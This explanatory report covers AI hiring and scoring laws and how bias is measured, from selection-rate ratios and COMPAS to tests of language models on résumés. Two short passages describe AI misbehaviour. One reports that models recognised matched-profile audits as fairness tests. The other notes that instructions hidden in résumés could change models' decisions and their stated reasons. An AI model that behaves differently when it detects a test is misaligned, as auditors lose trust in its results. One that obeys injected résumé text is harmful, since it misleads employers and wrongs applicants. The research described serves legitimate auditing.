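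Local Law 144 requires the auditor to divide the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the ranking tool from the first section shortlists 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the *selection-rate ratio* for women is 0.67. The employer publishes that ratio and can keep using the tool under Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit does not cover age, disability or whether the tool picks good workers. City rules also limit the law to tools that outweigh every other criterion or can overrule human judgement, which gives employers considerable room to decide that theirs is exempt. The discussion of auditors covers how few employers comply.

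Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. This scored questionnaire covers the system, the data, the people affected and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where effects are small and brief, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. From Level II upwards, outside or internal experts review the system. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. Departments publish their assessments and must test for unintended bias before launch.

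The weak point is that departments score themselves. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the questionnaire lowers the system's risk score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 56%, which is Level III, then drops below 50% and becomes Level II, where a fully automated decision is allowed. Good precautions reduce risk, but this rule lets a department remove a human from the decision based on its own account of those precautions.

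US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems and write an impact assessment before deployment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment. Agencies must also monitor the system once it is in use, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The 2024 memorandum that this one replaced explicitly told agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, while the current one requires them to consider effects on civil rights.

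### How the laws compare

| Law | Before or after use | Who assesses | What they measure | What the public sees | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Mostly before, plus monitoring and a right to explanation | Usually the developer; some deployers assess effects on rights | Risks, data quality, accuracy, robustness | A database entry, usually without test results | National authorities |
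| Colorado, 2024 (never applied) | Both | Deployer | Risk of discrimination, performance | A general statement about systems and risks | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| Colorado, 2026 (from January 2027) | After, apart from notice and documentation | A human reviewer, one case at a time | Nothing about the system as a whole | Notice that a tool is in use | A court, at the attorney general's request |
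| New York City | Before, then yearly | Independent auditor | Selection-rate ratios by sex and race | Summary of the audit | The city can fine employers that skip the audit; a bad ratio stops nothing |
| Canada, federal | Before, with updates | The department; experts from Level II | Impact score, unintended bias | The assessment | The department; the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| US federal agencies | Before, with monitoring and appeals | The agency | Performance, expected benefits, effects on rights | A yearly list of AI uses and a summary of waivers | The agency |

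New York's law is the only one that requires a bias figure to be published, and the only one that always requires an outside assessor. None of the laws sets a minimum level of accuracy. In Canada and in US agencies, the organisation that wants to use a system is usually also the one that can stop it. This arrangement worked in Amsterdam but failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### The ranking tool under two regimes

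Suppose a vendor brings the ranking tool to market in Germany and Colorado in 2028. Of 1,000 applicants, it will shortlist 250, including 150 who would do the job well. It will reject another 50 who would also have done the job well.

For the German market, the vendor writes down the jobs the tool is for, examines old recruiting records for bias, and sets pass marks. It tests the tool and states that it is 85% accurate. It then concludes that its own work conforms to the Act, signs a declaration saying so, and registers the tool. No outsider has to see the tests first, although an authority can demand the file later. The vendor decides whether missing a quarter of the good applicants is acceptable for the tool's purpose, unless a technical standard or an authority settles the matter. A private employer then has to tell applicants about the tool and assign a competent person to oversee it.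 A city government using the same tool would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

In Colorado, the vendor gives the employer a description of the tool's uses, data and known limitations, and the employer posts a notice on its careers page. After the ranking, 750 rejected applicants receive an explanation and can ask for a review. If one in ten asks, and good applicants are no more likely to ask than others, a recruiter rereads 75 résumés. Only five of the 50 rejected applicants who would have done the job well are in that group, leaving 45 without a review.

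Similarly, each rejected woman sees only her own result, so she cannot know that the tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The German vendor could find that gap before release if its test data resemble the employer's applicants.

### Checks before use or rights afterwards?

That gap is the best argument for checks before use, since bias shows only across many decisions. Rights that apply after a decision also depend on people to challenge it, and those people may be ill, busy or unaware that anything is wrong. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots never got in touch, and recipients' later wins at the tribunal did not stop the scheme.

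Checks before use have their own problems. Smart Check did well in the laboratory but badly on real applications. A developer that assesses itself can set easy thresholds, and rules like the EU's depend on technical standards that took longer to write than legislators expected. Businesses also reasonably object to the cost, since a small employer with a harmless tool may have to produce much the same paperwork as a large one with a dangerous tool.

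Rights that apply after a decision can catch mistakes that tests miss, such as a tool misreading one applicant's dates of employment. They cover the version of the tool that made the decision, which may have changed since it was tested. Legislators can create these rights without first agreeing on how accurate or equal a system should be. Complaints can also lead investigators to a wider fault, as those of two small childcare businesses did in the Netherlands.

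California combines the two approaches in rules that take effect on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules cover fewer systems, only those that make a decision without real human involvement, but give people more rights. A business must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. An employer need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

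For bias and general inaccuracy, the case for checks before use seems stronger, because reviews of individual decisions reveal such faults only if somebody counts the results. Colorado could do some of that counting, since deployers must keep records for three years and the attorney general must report on enforcement every year from January 2028. Under the act, the report must cover lawsuits and the 60-day periods for fixing violations, but it does not have to include how many people asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the decision.

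## How is bias measured in a system that scores people?

The selection-rate ratio that New York makes employers publish comes from American employment law and predates AI hiring tools by decades. Suppose a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 105 of 500 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70.

Four federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* in 1978. Under the rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 for any race, sex or ethnic group generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact* or *disparate impact*. Both terms mean that a procedure that looks neutral works against one group. The rule is a rough guide to which procedures deserve a closer look. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can still defend it by showing that it measures what the job requires.

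The ratio is almost meaningless when the numbers are small. If a tool picks 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But 3–2 is the most even way to split five places between two groups, so no choice of five from those 20 applicants could pass. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.14 to 3.2.

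In the larger example, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.85. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that big less than one time in 1,000, so the gap is almost certainly real. The true ratio could still be slightly above 0.8.

With large numbers, a tool can pass despite a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. For example, a tool that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, even though it selects 800 fewer women. Under the federal rule, agencies may disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and act on a higher one if the gap is statistically and practically significant.

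The result also depends on whether the assessor counts passes or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.92, which is close to equal. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, a rate five times as high.

### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Selection rates ignore whether the people selected were the right ones. Assessors can check that by filling in the four-cell table of right and wrong predictions separately for each group. They then usually apply one of two definitions of fairness:

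- *Equal error rates*: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every group. A person without the predicted trait runs the same risk of a wrongful flag whatever group they belong to.
- *Equal predictive value*: the positive predictive value is the same in every group, so a flag means the same thing for everybody.

Technical papers call the first *error rate balance* or *equalized odds* and the second *predictive parity*. An imperfect tool cannot have both when base rates differ between groups, even though each seems like an obvious requirement for fairness.

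Suppose a lender's tool flags applicants who are likely to default, and the lender refuses them. Half the applicants in group A would default, and a fifth of those in group B would. In each group, the tool catches 60% of the defaulters, and 60% of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, would default | 300 | 120 |
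| Flagged, would repay | 200 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a flag is equally trustworthy in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

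FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *b* is again the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula comes from counting flags. The tool correctly flags a share *b*(1 − FNR) of the whole group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − *b*, the share without the trait, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, at least one of the error rates has to differ between them.

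The lender can choose which inequality to accept. It could lower the false positive rate to 10% in both groups and keep the predictive value at 60%, but it would then catch only 15% of the defaulters in group A, against 60% in group B. Or it could equalize the error rates, catching 60% of defaulters in both groups with a false positive rate of 20%. In that case, 75% of the borrowers it flagged in group A would default, against 43% in group B.

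Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. Their first condition is *calibration*. For example, about 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% should have the trait. They also want people who have the trait to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not have it.

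In the proof, *y* is the average score among people with the trait, and *x* is the average score among people without it. Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate, *b*, so *by* + (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*. Rearranged, *x* / (1 − *y*) = *b* / (1 − *b*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*y* = 1 and *x* = 0).

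Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as much as to software. It does not justify every gap in error rates, because developers can often narrow one by collecting better data on the group the tool predicts badly.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, made this conflict widely known. Journalists at ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they checked whether 7,214 defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

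| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared error rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been flagged as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, compared predictive values and replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups. Another group of researchers defended COMPAS because it was calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed both sides' figures and explained that, because the two groups had different rates of reoffending, a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

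Base rates explain part of the gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's data. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and it would still have been 1.6 times as high if COMPAS had had the same detection rate and predictive value for both groups. The remaining difference arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the White ones.

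*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

A court cannot use arithmetic to decide which definition to prefer, because a false positive may keep someone in jail who would have done no harm, while a false negative may mean a new victim. Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates and every other figure in the table partly measure policing.

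### When the target is biased

A model learns to predict the outcome its developers chose as the right answer, known as the *target* or *label*. If the target is skewed against a group, the model can still pass all the tests above, because they compare its predictions with that same target.

The best-known case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The developer used health spending as a proxy for health need. Spending is easy to measure and sicker people cost more on average, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

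The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically referred patients to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

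Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that line. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the line were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The study covered one algorithm at one hospital system, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Comparing the scores with a direct measure of illness before release could have revealed it. Such a check can work with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the biased target in a similar data set from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

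### Proxies, overlapping groups and missing data

A model that doesn't take race or sex as an input can still use proxies for them. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none about race, but ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that COMPAS's formula included education and employment, which differ between racial groups. Assessors can test for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the remaining inputs.

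Deciding which proxies to remove is harder, since many also carry useful information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that the choice depends partly on the outcome being predicted. A person's neighbourhood may help predict arrests because police patrol it heavily, but be little help in predicting who commits crimes. Dropping it would then make a model worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting crime.

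Leaving a protected trait out of a model can also make its scores misleading. In Broward County, 47.5% of women COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated the risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

A tool can also shut out a group because it has little useful information about them. Suppose 20% of the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. The tool can pick out 250 people per 1,000 in the first group who have a 60% chance of doing well. It can't distinguish between applicants in the second group, perhaps people with foreign degrees, so it gives them all a 20% chance. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but an employer that shortlists everyone above 50% will take nobody from the second group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found in a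 case study that groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores and are then under-represented among the people selected.

Testing one trait at a time can miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. If a tool selects 40 Black men, 40 White women, 20 Black women and 20 White men from 100 applicants in each group, men and women are selected at the same rate, 30%, and so are Black and White applicants. Both ratios are 1.0, but Black women are half as likely to be selected as Black men. New York's audits cover such combinations, but the groups are smaller and there are more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

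Assessors often don't know every applicant's group because some applicants decline to say. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. Some assessors guess race or sex from names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the guesses put one in five people from each group into the other, the ratio in the opening example rises from 0.70 to 0.83 and the tool passes.

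Less American data will soon be available for outside comparisons, too. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, proposed to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' employees. The law firm Seyfarth calls these figures the federal government's most comprehensive source of such information. The agency voted on December 8 to drop the 60-year-old requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that Colorado will collect the same data itself from July 2027. Employers can still count their own applicants.

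### Remedies and their limits

*Reweighting* the training records, as Amsterdam did, takes little work, and the finished model does not need data on anyone's group. But it helps only if the developer knows how the records are skewed, and the correction may not hold for real cases, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

*Changing the target* addresses the cause of bias when the old target was wrong. The manufacturer of the health algorithm worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, and one measure of bias fell by more than 80%. But changing the target makes the tool worse at its old task. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments, the 3% of patients ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending when the model predicted costs, and 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital that cares mainly about its budget might object. In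 hiring, a better target may not exist, since supervisors' ratings of workers can be biased too.

*Group thresholds* are the most direct remedy. In the opening example, the employer could lower the cut-off score for the second group until 150 of its 500 members passed, 45 more than before. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 30%, but two applicants with the same score could get different results because of their group. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, has prohibited employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

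The Supreme Court has also restricted what employers may do after seeing the results. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence that using the results would make it liable. But before giving a test, employers may still consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. This is a legal reason to measure bias before release, when a developer can still choose different inputs or a better target. An employer that has already ranked real applicants has much less freedom to change the outcome.

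### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact became part of American law in 1971. The Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. The requirements shut out more Black applicants, and the court held that the company could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

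1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In 2023 the EEOC published guidance on applying these rules to AI hiring tools. But an executive order of April 2025 rejected disparate-impact liability, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declared the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, because almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. It would limit liability to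 practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related.

In reply, a group of former agency leaders point out that the Supreme Court has applied disparate impact for decades without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*). Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, adds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows thinks these tools should still be judged in law by whether they measure what the job requires.

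New Haven's behaviour supports the Justice Department's worry about incentives, but presuming that a tool is related to the job would also weaken the legal pressure on employers to find out whether it works. The opinion also puts developers in an awkward position. Under it, even neutral changes count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, but refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact can be evidence of discrimination.

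Other agencies are following. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases. The EEOC asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

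None of this repeals the 1991 statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses that workers can still sue under Title VII and state law. The opinion also does not address age-based disparate impact, which a separate statute covers. An employer using a biased tool therefore has less to fear from federal agencies than before, but can still lose in court.

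### What one ratio tells a buyer

Suppose a vendor advertises a selection-rate ratio of 0.90. If the vendor also gives the size of each group, the buyer can work out whether the tool selected the groups at similar rates in that data set and how much chance could have affected the result. The ratio doesn't account for who was qualified, so it can't show whether the tool picks good workers or makes more mistakes about one group. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove that the tool is unfair.

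The ratio may also change when a buyer sets its own cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. The ratio is 0.90 if an employer passes 84% of the higher-scoring group, 0.76 if it passes 50%, and 0.52 if it passes 5%. A vendor can therefore report a good ratio from a lenient cut-off for a tool that its customers use to select only a few people.

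Combining data from several employers can even reverse the result. In this invented example, women do worse than men at both employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer Y | 80 of 800 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 294 of 1,000 (29%) | 1.63 |

Women appear to have the advantage in the combined figures only because most of them applied to the employer that selects more people. A buyer should ask for the counts for each job and cut-off, including counts for combinations of sex and race. It should also ask what outcome the tool was trained to predict. Error rates would be more informative, but a hiring vendor can rarely calculate them properly because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Before signing the contract, the buyer can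 at least run the tool on its own past applicants and calculate the ratio at the cut-off it plans to use.

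## How are language models tested for bias?

A scoring tool such as COMPAS predicts one outcome from a fixed list of inputs, whereas a general language model has no fixed task. An employer using a language model decides how to word the request, what other information to include, and whether to ask for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking. Any of these choices may change the outcome of a bias test, so a result applies only to the way the auditor used the model.

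The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues compared four models' scores for résumés with their yes-or-no decisions on the same résumés. The cut-off score that best matched the decisions was 53 out of 100 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 65 suggests that MiniMax-M3 would shortlist the candidate and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not.

Auditors can ask a model about stereotypes, give it matched profiles to judge, or test the whole product that an employer would use.

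### Questions about stereotypes

Question sets are the easiest method to run. Two well-known ones, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measure whether a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one. A third, BBQ, consists of questions about short passages. Some passages leave out the information needed to answer, which tests whether the model relies on a stereotype instead.

Wording can distort the answers, for instance if a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with mirrored statements. A model rates its agreement with a claim favouring female managers from −2 to 2, then with an otherwise identical claim favouring male managers. The researchers reverse the sign of the second rating and average the two, so a model that mildly agrees with both claims gets 1 and −1, for an average of zero. Across 12 languages, all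 ten models tested favoured female managers and older workers. But the scoring software initially counted some disagreement in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral, which affected 4.9% of the answers until the researchers corrected it.

### Matched profiles

Matched-profile tests began as experiments on human employers. In a 2004 study, researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

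Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, answering yes or no for each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.1% of all pairs, which is a 2.1-percentage-point advantage for White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

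A weakness of matched profiles is that models can often tell they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. When four applications differed only in the applicant's name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what such a request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality.

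In the disguised version, none of the gaps between racial groups was statistically significant. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to any racial gap in those rankings. Rewording the instructions did not reverse the racial gap in ratings when the researchers compared comparable applications. It had seemed to do so in an initial comparison, but the applicants with Black names there had different applications from the others.

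### Wang, Shen and Thaler's test of 29 models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public labour-market data and wrote eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. The résumés stated these traits explicitly. Each model had to choose one candidate from each of 400 pairs per occupation, or 70,800 pairs in all.

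The candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β* × (difference in the trait) + weighted differences in qualifications

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks the first candidate, and *β* is the *log ratio* for the trait. For women, *β* was 0.119 in the 20 models that had received *alignment training*, which adapts a model to follow instructions and respect human norms. If the first candidate is a woman and the second is an equally qualified man, *p* / (1 − *p*) = e^0.119 = 1.126, so these models chose women about 13% more often than men. This makes *p* about 0.53, so the models would choose the woman in about 53 of 100 such pairs.

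The models chose Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates (a log ratio of 0.079), and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability (−0.066). All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the bias for disability varied by model. Being female helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, but less than an extra three months of work experience.

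To isolate the effect of alignment training, the researchers compared ten models before and after it. The table shows their log ratios converted to percentages, along with their main benchmark for human employers, an analysis of 169 experiments with fictitious job applications.

| Compared with an equally qualified candidate | Models before alignment | Same models after | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
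| Women | 3% more often | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black candidates | 2% more often | 10% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled candidates | 3% less often | 8% less often | 41% less often |

Alignment increased the log ratios for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the one for disabled candidates. But before alignment the models chose almost at random and hardly responded to anything in a résumé, including qualifications. Alignment also made the weights on qualifications three to five times as large. Sensitivity to sex and race grew only slightly faster than sensitivity to education. Measured against the weight on a year of education, the advantage for women rose only from 1.2 years to 1.3, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

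Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fared worse because the training data rarely discuss it. In the safety-related training data for one family of models, Olmo 3, passages advocating equality for disabled people were 40% rarer than passages advocating racial equality. The explanation is plausible, but only Olmo 3 had fully open training data, and the researchers did not test the idea by retraining a model on more balanced data.

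The comparison with human employers is also rough. A real employer can call both applicants back, whereas the models had to choose one, and most experiments on employers signal race through names. The comparison also depends on which study of employers is used. A large experiment at Fortune 500 companies found that Black applicants got only about 9% fewer callbacks than White applicants.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

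A well-known University of Washington study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested résumé screening with three *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put different first names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% that matched each job best. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9%, and women's did better in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

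The 85% is a share of tests, each covering one model and one occupation, not the share of places that went to White applicants. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap. With enough résumés, a model that selected 51% of one group and 49% of another would favour the first group in 100% of tests. Wang and colleagues' 8% measures how much more often models chose Black candidates, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

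The results went in opposite directions partly because of how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they repeated the test with equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. An applicant with an unfamiliar name would still be at a disadvantage, but the developer would have a different problem to fix. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), the researchers' later summary for the Brookings Institution, explains the choice of names but does not mention the reversal.

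The type and age of the model also matter. The embedding models in the 2024 study all derived from a model trained only to predict text, and were then trained specifically to match and sort texts. Wang and colleagues' main results come from aligned chat models. Gao and colleagues give the best evidence that the model itself matters, because they kept the names, jobs and prompt the same across models and still found opposite gaps. But only one of their models dates from 2023, so it can't represent a whole generation.

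The way a résumé signals race may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues stated race outright, which few American applicants do. Castleman and colleagues gave models two equally qualified candidates and allowed them to choose neither. Most models were more likely to pick one of the two when an award or membership revealed race and sex than when only a name did. With these explicit signals, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

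| Study | Models | Signal of race | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | 3 embedding models | First name | Select the closest 10% | White names ahead in most tests; Black names ahead more often when names were equally common |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models, 2023–2026 | Full name | Yes or no | The 2023 model favours White names; later ones favour Black names or neither |
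| Wang and colleagues | 20 aligned models | Stated outright | Choose one of two | Black candidates chosen 8% more often |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent chat models | Full name | Rating, yes or no, ranking with ties | No significant gap |

No study has varied all of these factors together, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The results also don't show that newer models consistently favour minorities. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of research published in 2025, reports that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues, however, found no additional effect from combining race and sex. An employer can't safely infer from any of these studies which groups its own tool favours.

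### Testing a tool's readiness for hiring

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy and colleagues treat being ready for use in hiring as a property of the whole configured system, including who has permission to change its rules. They used an AI model to write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications for each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to surgeon. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each judged every résumé 20 times.

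Scores out of 100 were the format most sensitive to missing qualifications. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, each model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no answers were much less reliable. The shortlisting rate fell in only two jobs for the worst model and in 12 for the best. When the researchers gave the models a checklist of qualifications, the share of missing ones the models identified ranged from 26% to 87%.

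The researchers also varied applicants' surnames to signal whether they belonged to India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and found no significant overall difference in scores. Some individual scores still differed sharply, with one model giving 55 and 78 to two otherwise identical applicants. Such gaps went in both directions, and the researchers picked them out afterwards from many results, so they show instability more than bias against one group. In a parallel test with American names, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored some ethnic and gender groups differently, while the other three models showed no significant gaps.

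The study also compared defences against unauthorised requests from staff and instructions hidden in résumés. Clear permissions and marking such text as untrusted helped, but how much depended on the model. When an attack changed a decision, the model's stated reasons also became unreliable.

The study is a useful template, but it has limits. The résumés were synthetic, and 15 experts who reviewed pairs of them agreed with the intended ranking only about 80% of the time. The study did not test whether the models picked people who would do the job well. It also did not observe recruiters, and biased advice can change their decisions.

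### Do question-set scores predict decisions?

A model that reproduces stereotypes in one task may not act on them in another. Roy and colleagues asked their four models to invent names for people in various jobs. Fewer than 1% of the orthopaedic surgeons had female names, compared with more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. About 8–11% of the names signalled a Scheduled Caste or Tribe, although these groups make up about 29% of India's population. The same models showed no significant caste gap when they scored résumés.

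Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether models that associate certain Chilean surnames with the upper class also favour those surnames in decisions. Eight models first divided 100 points among possible social statuses for each surname. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common ones. The models then judged otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, the results ruled out all but a very small effect of the surname, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

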